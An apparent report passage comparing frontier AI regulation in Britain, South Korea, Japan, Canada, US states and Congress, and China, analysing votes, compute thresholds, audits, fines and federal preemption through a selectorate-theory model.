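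The government's language grew firmer in the autumn. On 12 October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and announced amendments to a cybersecurity bill to deal with serious AI incidents and loss of control. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objecting that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". At the end of November Burnham told MPs that AI was at a "tipping point". He made controlling it the main goal of Britain's year leading the G20, with a "Manchester compact" to be signed in November 2027. Burnham may be more willing to accept binding rules that cover everyone than to adopt them for Britain alone. If so, step 1 understates what his government would agree to.

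### South Korea: a near-unanimous vote on an unfinished rule

The South Korean National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024 by 260 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions. President Yoon Suk Yeol had declared martial law three weeks earlier, and the Assembly had since impeached him. His People Power Party held 108 of the 300 seats, and the opposition Democratic Party controlled the chamber with about 170. The 260 votes for the Act must therefore have included at least 68 from Yoon's party and at least 130 from the Democrats.

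The Act's contents help explain its broad support, since members could vote for it as industrial policy, safety policy or both. It merged 19 bills, and much of it promotes the industry through support for research, data centres and training. Developers of the largest models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. Companies must also label AI-generated content and manage the risks of "high-impact" uses such as medical devices and loan decisions.

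The members also voted without knowing how many developers the safety duties would cover, because the Act left the compute threshold to a later decree. The government set it at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European figure. Epoch AI's list of models above even 10^25 FLOP, which runs to about mid-2025, includes none from a South Korean developer. When the Act took effect on 22 January 2026, its strictest duties were therefore more likely to apply to American companies than to domestic ones.

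South Korea's penalties are small. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, for offences such as failing to tell users that they are dealing with generative AI. The European ceiling of €15 million is several hundred times higher. A developer that neglects its safety duties can be fined only if it disobeys an order to stop or correct the violation. The ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least a year, after start-ups complained that they were not ready.

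South Korea ranks at step 3 because the duty to assess risks is legally enforceable. The ministry's power to order a company to stop a violation comes close to step 4, but the ministry has no general power to keep a dangerous model off the market. The scale does not include the size of the fine, so it makes South Korea look closer to the EU than it is in practice. A frontier developer would comply mainly to protect its reputation and its relations with the ministry, which is also how Japan expects its law to work.

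### Japan: why the Act has no penalties

Japan considered stronger rules. In February 2024 a project team in the governing Liberal Democratic Party drafted an outline for a law that would have let the government designate developers of large foundation models. Those developers would have had to test their models for safety, bring in outside experts to look for weaknesses, and report to the state, with penalties for violations. The law would have put Japan at step 3 around the time the EU was completing the AI Act.

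By the end of December 2024, a Japanese government study group had published a draft report recommending that the country rely on existing laws and voluntary measures wherever possible, and add new duties only where these were not enough. The AI Promotion Act, which Japan's parliament passed in May 2025, followed this advice. Under the Act, the government draws up a national AI plan, investigates cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and gives companies guidance. Businesses have a duty to cooperate, but the Act sets no fine for refusing.

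Slow adoption was one reason Japan's ministers were wary of penalties. A government survey in the 2023 fiscal year found that 9% of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 46% in the United States and 56% in China. Ministers wanted to make Japan the friendliest country in the world for developing and using AI, and feared that penalties would discourage companies that were already hesitant. In the earlier formula, they assigned a high value to c, the growth each resident would lose under a rule.

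Japanese officials also had reason to expect companies to comply without the threat of penalties. Ministries have long steered industries through informal guidance, and companies often follow it because they will need the ministry's goodwill later or fear public embarrassment. Such guidance probably works better on a Japanese bank or carmaker than on a foreign AI developer with few ties to the ministry. Existing laws on copyright, personal data and product safety still apply, with their own penalties, but none requires a developer to evaluate a frontier model.

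Japan's governing coalition lost its lower-house majority in October 2024 and needed votes from other parties to pass the Act, but this does not explain why the Act has no penalties. The government left them out of its own bill, and the main opposition party was generally more open to regulation than the Liberal Democrats.

Japan's public computing also makes it likely that the country will someday have a frontier developer. Prabhakar and colleagues report that ABCI 3.0, a public supercomputer that opened in January 2025, has 6,128 Nvidia chips and a peak speed of 6.22 × 10^18 operations per second. At that speed it could complete 10^25 operations in about 19 days and 10^26 in about six months, although real training runs reach only a fraction of the peak. A government that hopes for a domestic developer may try to protect that future industry from binding rules.

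### A check from Canada

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act failed without Parliament voting it down. Justin Trudeau's government introduced it in June 2022 as part of a larger bill on privacy. It would have regulated "high-impact" systems, and the government later proposed amendments to cover general-purpose models. Some offences carried fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of global revenue, a higher percentage than the EU can impose on model developers. The bill was still in committee when Trudeau suspended Parliament in January 2025, which ended it. Evan Solomon, appointed AI minister later that year, said he would not bring the bill back in its old form and stressed economic benefits instead. Trudeau led a minority government and needed votes from other parties, so veto players may have slowed the bill, but they do not explain why the next government chose not to revive it.

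### Testing the explanations

| Explanation | Expected pattern | Clearest contrary case |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition size | Similar coalitions produce similar rules | Japan, compared with South Korea |
| Domestic frontier firm | Countries without one regulate more readily | Japan |
| Veto players | Fewer veto players make a new rule easier | United Kingdom |
| Dependence on the United States | Dependent allies avoid binding rules | South Korea |

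South Korea adopted a stronger rule than Japan, Britain or Canada, and its directly elected president needs a larger share of the voters than a prime minister does. This is weak evidence for the coalition-size explanation, because the selectorate formula predicts almost no difference between coalitions of many millions. South Korea's Act also came from an Assembly that the president's opponents controlled, while he was suspended from office. Britain gives a cleaner test. Labour kept the same electoral system and a large majority from 2024 to 2026, but moved from promising a bill to saying the country did not need one.

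The presence of frontier firms explains part of the EU's outcome, since Mistral and Aleph Alpha helped to weaken the rules, but the EU still adopted the strictest law of the five. Japan and Canada had no developer on Epoch AI's list and still adopted no binding rule. Britain is an ambiguous case because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but an American owner, so much of its profit goes abroad. A large local developer can also increase concern about AI. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy, traces British worries about catastrophic risk to DeepMind's progress from around 2012.

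Whether domestic AI firms exceed a rule's threshold may matter more than whether a country has such firms. The EU and South Korea both set thresholds that their own developers had not reached at the time, so the heaviest duties fell first on foreign firms. This probably made the rules easier to pass. Britain and Japan could have set similar thresholds but chose not to, so being able to spare domestic firms at first is not enough to produce a rule.

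The veto-player explanation fits these cases worst. A British government with a majority needs no other party's consent. The House of Lords can delay most bills by about a year, but by convention it does not reject a bill that carries out a manifesto promise. Labour won more than 400 of the 650 seats in the Commons and had promised binding AI rules in its manifesto, so almost nothing outside the government stood in its way. The EU needed agreement between the Parliament and a large majority of governments, yet it produced the strictest law. South Korea had a divided government and a president with a veto, though the bill's 260 votes would have been enough to override him. In both places, the people whose consent was needed mostly wanted some kind of law, whereas the British government lost interest.

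All five jurisdictions depend heavily on the United States for advanced chips, cloud computing and defence, so dependence alone cannot explain why they differ. South Korea is the clearest example of a dependent country adopting binding rules anyway. It hosts about 28,500 American troops, yet it put legal duties on the developers of the largest models, most of whom are American.

This explanation may still hold if timing is taken into account. The EU and South Korea passed their AI Acts before Trump returned to office in January 2025, while the American government still had a reporting rule for large training runs. Britain had not drafted its bill by then, Canada's lapsed that month, and Japan passed its Act in May. Since then the EU has postponed some duties and South Korea has put off its fines. Allies that depend on the United States may therefore regulate only when it does.

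Japan also counts against the view that the change in American policy led governments to drop binding rules. Its study group settled on voluntary measures before Trump took office, though after his election in November 2024. Ministers in Tokyo might have anticipated the change, but slow adoption of AI and a preference for informal guidance would have led them to the same choice. Internal British and Japanese government documents would be better evidence than another case, because they could show whether officials dropped binding duties out of concern for growth or for relations with Washington.

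## The United States: why states have passed binding rules and Congress has not

American state legislatures regulate the same AI companies as Congress and together answer to the same voters. Comparing them avoids many of the differences, such as national culture and dependence on foreign chips and defence, that complicate a comparison of Britain with South Korea. Since September 2025, California, New York and Illinois have enacted binding rules for frontier developers, while Congress has enacted none. President Trump has tried to stop the states from going further.

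### What the states passed

| Bill | Developers covered | Main duties | Votes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Models above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in computing | Safety plan, ability to shut down, annual audit | About three to one in each chamber | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 FLOP, heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework, incident reports | 29–8 in the Senate | Signed, September 2025 |
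| New York RAISE Act | As in SB 53, after amendment | As in SB 53, with faster incident reports | 58–1 and 119–22, before amendment | Signed, December 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, plus annual audits from 2028 | 52–5 and 110–0 | Signed, July 2026 |
| Utah HB 286 | Above 10^26 FLOP, heaviest duties from $500 million in revenue | Safety plan, child protection plan, incident reports | No dissent in a House committee | Died, 2026 |

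OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. Elon Musk supported it, and after the bill was amended, Anthropic concluded that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that a rule based on a model's size could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener. It has no audit or shutdown requirement, but large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while several industry trade groups opposed it. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, approves of the bill's limited requirements but points out that a company can comply by publishing very little. Musk's company xAI, for instance,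 describes its precautions only briefly and in general terms.

New York's bill also became milder after it reached the governor. The version that passed the legislature in June 2025 forbade developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Technology investors and trade groups opposed it, and an industry-funded super PAC later targeted one of its sponsors. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with California's and to cut the maximum fine to $3 million.

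Illinois then required the audits that California had dropped. The vote counts in the table come from Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) confirms that the House was unanimous. Democrats held 78 House seats, so at least 32 Republicans voted for the bill. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, objected that no credible market in independent AI audits existed yet. DLA Piper (2026) calls Illinois the first state to require third-party audits, although Capitol News Illinois (2026) reports that New York requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough for the law to cover it.

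The audits may be weaker than they sound. Bullock notes that each company will choose and pay its own auditor, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. Bullock also notes that the Illinois law gives no agency explicit power to write more detailed rules. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A $3 million fine is 0.6% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.006% for one with $50 billion, both well below the EU's ceiling of at least 3%.

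Two other California bills concern who would carry out such checks. SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed that private bodies certify developers, who would then receive some protection in lawsuits, much as Dean Ball has suggested. The nonprofit Fathom backed it, while critics feared that it would shield companies from lawsuits by people they had harmed. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state. Neither bill set a compute threshold, and neither is among the state frontier laws that Bullock compared in July 2026.

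In December 2026 only California has a frontier law in force, which puts the state at step 2 on the bindingness scale. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois will reach step 3 a year later, when its audits begin.

### Utah's Republican bill

Republicans control both chambers of Utah's legislature and the governorship, so Democrats could not have blocked HB 286. Its author, Representative Doug Fiefia, is a Republican who used to work in sales at Google. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents to the state within 15 days. It would also have required a child protection plan from companies whose chatbots had a million monthly users and were likely to attract minors, and it would have allowed whistleblowers to sue.

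The bill cleared a Utah House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia withdrew it. Both accounts could be true if he expected to lose. The timing suggests that the letter mattered, but a bill can pass a committee easily and still lack support in the other chamber.

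In June, Fiefia challenged a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in the Republican primary and won by 69.5% to 30.5%. Opposing the White House on AI evidently did not stop Republican voters from backing him, but many factors affect a local primary, so the result does not show that they liked his bill. He plans to reintroduce it in 2027.

### The fight over preemption

The White House letter was part of a wider campaign for preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws. In 2025, Republicans in Congress added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once its defeat was clear. Senators who voted to let states keep regulating would also not necessarily support a federal rule.

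Trump then turned to executive power, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules can override conflicting state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state law.

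But a lawsuit can change a state's law without a ruling. In 2024, Colorado passed a broad AI act that covered high-risk uses, not frontier training. After xAI and the Justice Department sued, the state replaced it in May 2026 with a law that relies largely on giving people notice. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, had long doubted the original act, so the lawsuits may only have hastened a change he wanted.

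A federal statute would be a surer way to displace state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would impose federal duties on frontier developers, including published safety frameworks and independent assessments, and place a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

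Bullock argues that the ban would have reached much further than those three laws. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down part of a California ban on selling certain meat because it in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which states could not do. By the same reasoning, a state rule on chatbots used by children could be struck down if companies could obey it only by training their models differently. The broad wording therefore gave child-safety groups a reason to oppose a bill about catastrophic risk. On 16 June, 203 state legislators wrote to Congress to oppose the ban. They were 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

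Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the ban when they introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a ban on new state obligations in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors and regulate how people use AI. The federal duties increase with a developer's size.

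| Developers covered | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any that has trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 FLOP | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, with an annual compliance audit |
| Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Pay a licensed outside body to assess continuously whether the precautions are adequate |

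Most violations could bring a fine of $1 million a day, so a month-long violation could cost ten times the maximum Illinois fine. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The suspension could last 45 days after a preliminary finding, and renewable periods of 90 days after a full finding. This would put the United States at step 4. It would also let the government stop a training run, which the European Commission cannot do.

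On 19 November, sixteen days after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, Trahan published an outline that turned the ban into a "floor", under which federal law would override only state laws that were less protective. Large developers would face continuous assessment once they had spent $5 billion on AI in three years, and the Commerce Department would eventually choose the assessors (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). By the end of November, Trahan had not released the full text and Obernolte had not endorsed the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

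The timing suggests that the election strengthened Trahan's bargaining position. She had accepted a ceiling on state rules when Republicans controlled the House and a bill without a Republican partner had little chance of passing. But she had also faced months of criticism from state legislators and safety groups, including an advertising campaign in Massachusetts, and might have moved towards a floor anyway.

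### What companies might concede for a single rulebook

The industry might accept a binding federal law only if it preempts state rules. If the federal rule replaces state rules, a company is better off when complying with it costs less than the state rules the company would expect if Congress did nothing. If stricter state rules survive, the company is better off only when the federal rule plus the further cost of those state rules comes to less than that amount.

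For example, suppose complying with the first state law costs a company 10 and each close copy adds 1, so three states' laws cost it 12. The company would oppose a federal law with continuous outside assessment that cost 20. If it expects ten more states to pass laws that differ enough to add 2 each, the expected cost of complying with state laws rises to 32, and it would accept the federal law as a ceiling. But if the federal law is only a floor, and stricter state rules costing 15 remain, the total is 35 and the company would oppose it again.

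Companies would therefore concede more to Congress as states pass more laws and as those laws differ more. The three existing laws share so much text that Crowell & Moring call them essentially a national framework, so companies have less reason to make large concessions to escape them. Trump's campaign against state laws also makes companies less willing to accept duties from Congress, if they expect the White House to deter other states from passing laws.

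CCIA estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it from extra tax revenue as companies adopt AI faster. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on the trade group's own assumptions. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but only two frontier bills became law that year, so most of the 131 could not have concerned frontier training. Although the FRONTIER Act as introduced offered companies a ceiling in the areas it covered, CCIA was not among the nine organisations whose praise Trahan's office published.

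The industry is also divided over how much regulation it wants. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments before training and a government power to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Anthropic already does some of this voluntarily, so a law would cost it less than a competitor that does not. A legislator seeking industry consent could probably get Anthropic's more easily than CCIA's.

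### The votes in the next Congress

From January 2027, Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats. Republicans will hold at least 173 House seats, and the count omits the remaining three. The table shows how many Republican votes a frontier AI bill would need if every Democrat supported it and every member voted.

| Route | Votes in the Senate | Republican senators needed | Votes in the House | Republican representatives needed |
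|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump signs the bill | 60, to end a filibuster | 4 | 218 | 0 |
| Congress overrides his veto | 67 | 11 | 290 | Up to 31 |

Without Trump's signature, a bill would therefore need seven more Republican senators and up to 31 more Republican representatives. To override a veto, Democrats would have to persuade a quarter of Senate Republicans and about 18% of House Republicans. Each Democrat who votes no raises the number of Republicans needed, and Democrats disagree about what a bill should do. Some want to ban superintelligence, while Representative Ted Lieu, who joins the House leadership in January, is drafting a testing and audit bill and would reject a federal ceiling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

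Congress has procedures for avoiding these hurdles, but they are poorly suited to AI rules. A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, which is why Republicans attached the 2025 moratorium to one, but Senate rules exclude provisions that affect the budget only incidentally. A safety rule attached to the annual defence bill would be harder to veto. Trump vetoed that bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. Both parties wanted that bill, so a frontier AI rule would pass this way only if its opponents were willing to tolerate it.

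A federal law before 2029 therefore probably needs Trump's consent. The Associated Press reports that he has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry, which he sees as vital to global competition and the stock market. But he has also demanded "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes. The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July came close to offering that for frontier safety. Trahan's November version does not, so it may attract more Democrats but be less likely to get his signature.

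A statute would also limit the president's discretion. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock calls this a de facto licensing regime. The episode suggests that the administration is less opposed to restricting a developer than to having Congress write the rules. Under the FRONTIER Act, the federal government could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's emergency orders, which companies could challenge in court. That protection might appeal to companies but not to a president who prefers to decide case by case.

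Both sides can also go without a federal AI law for a while. Democrats can pursue stronger rules in the states, and Trump keeps his executive powers and his lawsuits. None of the three speakers on the panel that Keith covered in December expressed confidence that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, was more hopeful and told the Associated Press that state laws had increased the pressure on Congress to act. By 4 December, lawmakers had not agreed whether federal rules should preempt state ones.

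### Vetoes, geography or party coalitions

The number of veto players explains why a federal law would be hard to pass, but not the record of the past two years. The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in late November, so neither a filibuster nor a veto had stopped it. Republican leaders decided which bills got a vote, and the Associated Press reports that they concentrated on supporting innovation. Utah also counts against this explanation, because one party controlled every body that had to approve HB 286. Vetoes did shape what the states enacted, because Newsom and Hochul could each insist on a weaker law than the legislature had passed.

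Where the industry is located should matter because a state can protect its residents from AI risks while people elsewhere bear most of the cost. Suppose a national rule gives Americans safety benefits worth 80, spread evenly, and costs the industry's owners and employees 100. Illinois has about 4% of the population, so its residents receive 3.2 of the benefits. If they bear 2 of the cost, they gain 1.2. California has about 12% of the population, so its residents receive 9.6, but if they bear 60 of the cost, they lose 50.4. The country as a whole loses 20, so Congress would reject the rule too.

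Where developers are located fits the strength of the laws better than the order in which states passed them. Illinois, which has no leading frontier developer, requires annual audits, while the governor of California, the industry's home state, vetoed them. Yet California was also the first state to pass a frontier law. It could do so once its legislators had cut the cost to companies, and the law's author, Wiener, was unusually determined. Location also doesn't explain why Utah's HB 286 failed to pass, since Utah, like Illinois, has no large frontier developer.

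An explanation based on party coalitions fits more of the cases. Democrats controlled the governorship and both chambers in all three states that enacted frontier laws, and in about 16 of the 50 states overall. If adoption were unrelated to party, the chance that all three states would come from those 16 would be about 3%. But New York and Illinois borrowed from California, so the three decisions were not independent. All three are also among the six most populous states, which have larger governments and more bargaining power over companies.

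Republican legislators do not seem to oppose such rules as a group. At least 32 voted for the Illinois bill, 98 signed the letter against preemption, and those on the Utah committee let HB 286 through. The difference between Illinois and Utah may lie in how much Republican legislators depend on the White House. An Illinois Republican in the minority could vote for a bill that was going to pass anyway, whereas Utah's Republican senators would have enacted the law themselves over the president's objection. Trump has close ties to the industry. Lau and colleagues report that in November he pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang.

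This explanation is hard to disprove because an analyst can nearly always find some supporter whose wishes match what a politician did. Trump might also oppose state laws because he believes they would slow growth, regardless of who supports him. The 2027 state sessions will offer a better test, because Democrats won full control of six more states in November. If party coalitions matter, those states should adopt frontier rules more often than Republican states of similar size. Another Republican legislature will consider HB 286 while Trump is still president, and if it passes the bill despite his renewed opposition, that would count against the explanation.

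## States without competitive elections: China, the Gulf monarchies and others

Where elections are not competitive, a leader depends on a small group, such as senior party officials, generals or a ruling family. Selectorate theory predicts that this leader will adopt rules that protect the group but few that cost its members money for everyone's benefit. For AI, that suggests strict control over what chatbots tell the public and weak control over dangerous capabilities.

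The earlier formula needs one more term to show this. Let K be the total value to the coalition of whatever in a rule helps it stay in power, shared equally among its W members. Each member then favours the rule if

b − c + K/W > L/W

Suppose a censorship rule makes nobody safer (b = 0), costs each resident 1 (c = 1), costs the industry 100 (L = 100) and is worth 150 to the coalition (K = 150). A pure safety rule also costs the industry 100, but it gives each resident a safety benefit of 2 (b = 2), costs residents nothing (c = 0) and has no separate value to the coalition (K = 0). In a coalition of 20, each member gains 1.5 from the censorship rule and loses 3 from the safety rule. In a coalition of 100, each member loses 0.5 from the censorship rule and gains 1 from the safety rule.

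But AI that escapes human control would threaten rulers too. If the coalition of 20 valued the safety rule at 80 because it protected their own power, each member would gain 1 and the leader could adopt it. The prediction therefore depends on what rulers fear, which outsiders must infer mostly from speeches and official documents.

### What Chinese law requires

China's main rule is a set of interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023. Before offering the public a service that could influence opinion, a company must assess the service's security and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In practice, filing means seeking approval, because the CAC can decline to register the service. This puts China at step 4 on the bindingness scale, at least for public release.

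| Rule | In force since | Main duty | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures | August 2023 | Assessment and filing before public release | Content and social order |
| Labelling measures | September 2025 | Visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content | Deception |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | General tasks for the state | AI development and security |
| Rules on human-like services | July 2026 | Protection of users from dependence and self-harm | Social order and users' welfare |
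| Interim export registration | October 2026 | Registration before transferring listed technology abroad | Control of technology |

The assessment mostly tests what the model tells people. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America writes in Al Bayan (2026) that its main purpose is to check models against Chinese censorship rules. Under a 2024 technical document, a developer needed a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample of 1,000 had to be acceptable. The risks included subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy, but not self-replication or help with building weapons. A chatbot could therefore pass the assessment and still be able to help someone carry out a serious cyberattack.

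The 2023 measures exempt research and services that a company doesn't offer to the public, so they don't restrict most training. They affect training mainly by requiring developers to obtain data lawfully. Under the 2024 document, developers were also to reject any source with more than 5% illegal or harmful content. But under these measures a company can train a model of any size without notifying the regulator, as long as it keeps the model internal. The European AI Act has a similar gap.

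Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026) confirms that the AI provisions of the amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January. They commit the state to supporting research, training data and computing, and to improving ethical standards and risk monitoring. Although the provisions are national legislation, they do not require developers to test models for dangerous capabilities.

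The July 2026 rules cover services that imitate a human companion. A draft from December 2025 would have made providers remind users to take a break after two hours and have a person take over a conversation when a user threatened suicide. Chinese technology companies told Sacks that they were worried about complying, and some withdrew their AI agents from app stores. The rules protect ordinary users while burdening the industry, which one would not expect from the simple prediction about small coalitions. They also place little burden on the state and address a harm that could make families angry at the government.

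### A compute threshold for exports

In October 2026 China proposed a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the same figure used in American rules, but applied it to exports. Under the draft, a company would need a licence to transfer a large model's core technology abroad if the model reached that threshold, had at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), or ranked in the global top ten on measures such as performance or usage. The draft also lists chip designs, computing clusters and other technologies. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that since 16 October companies have had to register exports of everything on the list, although the licensing rules are not yet final.

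The compute threshold covered no Chinese model at first. By 20 October, according to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model was thought to have passed 10^26 FLOP, and the largest were at around 2 × 10^25. Four had more than 2 trillion parameters, but many Chinese models use only a small part of the network for each token (piece of text), which reduces the compute needed for training. One of Alibaba's has 2.4 trillion parameters and, judging by its name, uses 95 billion at a time. A standard estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters in use times the number of training tokens. Assuming 30 trillion tokens, that gives about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP for the Alibaba model. A model that used all 2.4 trillion parameters for each token would need about 4.3 × 10^26.

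China's commerce ministry justified its draft export controls on AI by citing the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure and the need to keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). ChinaTalk thinks the controls on frontier models are mainly meant to protect intellectual property. The draft fits that explanation better, because it doesn't restrict use inside China, where a dangerous model could also do harm, and it offers automatic licences for some exports of open-source AI, which is particularly easy to misuse. It also exempts technology already in the public domain, which gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rule takes effect.

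### Voluntary frameworks and a law that has not arrived

Since 2024, Chinese officials have written about the risk of losing control of AI. A safety framework produced that September under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) did not rule out future systems that replicate themselves and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines telling developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by AI agents. Developers may commission outside safety assessments, but the standards do not require them to.

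Mills (2026) reports in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* that a third version followed in September, extending the framework to agents and open-source models. A separate report on frontier risks, linked to the CAC, came out the same month. Sacks describes it as close to an American or European safety document because it recommends evaluating systems before deployment and covers catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence.

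State bodies are also developing tests for large models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes one that covers data leaks and hallucinations (confident but false answers). It could become the basis of a binding test, as the 2024 question bank did for content. For dangerous capabilities, though, China is closer to step 1 than to step 4. The scale gives it the higher score because it records the state's power over a release, not the state's reasons for using that power.

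A comprehensive AI law could change this, but progress has been slow. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025. In its 2026 plan, it promises to speed up comprehensive legislation, but none of the 14 bills due for submission to the legislature that year is on AI, according to the translation in The National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). *Emerging sectors in legislative focus* (Cao and Jiang, 2026) reports that the legislature's own plan in March mentioned only further research on AI legislation.

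In November 2026 an official of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning ministry, again promised faster work on a "basic and comprehensive" AI law. Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, noted that the country still had no national law devoted to AI. Three days later, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), the legislature's standing committee adopted laws on Antarctica and cross-border corruption and ratified the agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, but it passed no AI law. China still had no comprehensive AI law in December.

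The NDRC's plans include safety standards for the whole life of a model, so they could cover training. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI* reports that the same official wanted developers to disclose safety incidents and vulnerabilities. But he also promised transition periods and "sandboxes", in which firms can try out products under looser rules. SBS's *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화* relays Bloomberg's view that Beijing is trying to strike a balance in response to fears of AI escaping control or aiding cyberattacks.

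### Who decides in China

The Communist Party's top leadership sets the direction of China's AI policy. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control". That phrase gives ministries a reason to work on keeping AI under control, but it does not specify how much growth they should give up to do so.

Chinese agencies have different stakes in AI rules. The CAC answers to a party commission and is responsible for what people see online, so it has the strongest interest in rules on content. The ministries of industry and of science want Chinese companies to catch up with American ones, and the NDRC must meet growth targets. The security services worry about foreign models as well as domestic dissent. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for a comprehensive system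 to prevent and control AI risks. Sacks adds that Chen described the danger to the party as "cognitive warfare", in which hostile forces use AI to spread political rumours.

Mid-level officials work out the details with academics, companies and think tanks, as Chun and colleagues describe, while local officials mainly check that the results suit the party's goals. This process gives firms a chance to soften a rule before it is final. For example, the draft of the 2023 measures required developers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of their training data. Companies objected that this was impossible, and the final version required them only to take effective steps to improve it.

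Official advisers also disagree about how much to restrain the industry. At a forum in Hong Kong in late 2026, Gao Wen, a member of the national advisory committee on AI, argued that "development is paramount", according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Gao would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Another speaker, Gong Ke, called for mandatory incident reporting. Both positions allow for some binding rules, and Gao's exception covers part of what Western safety researchers fear most.

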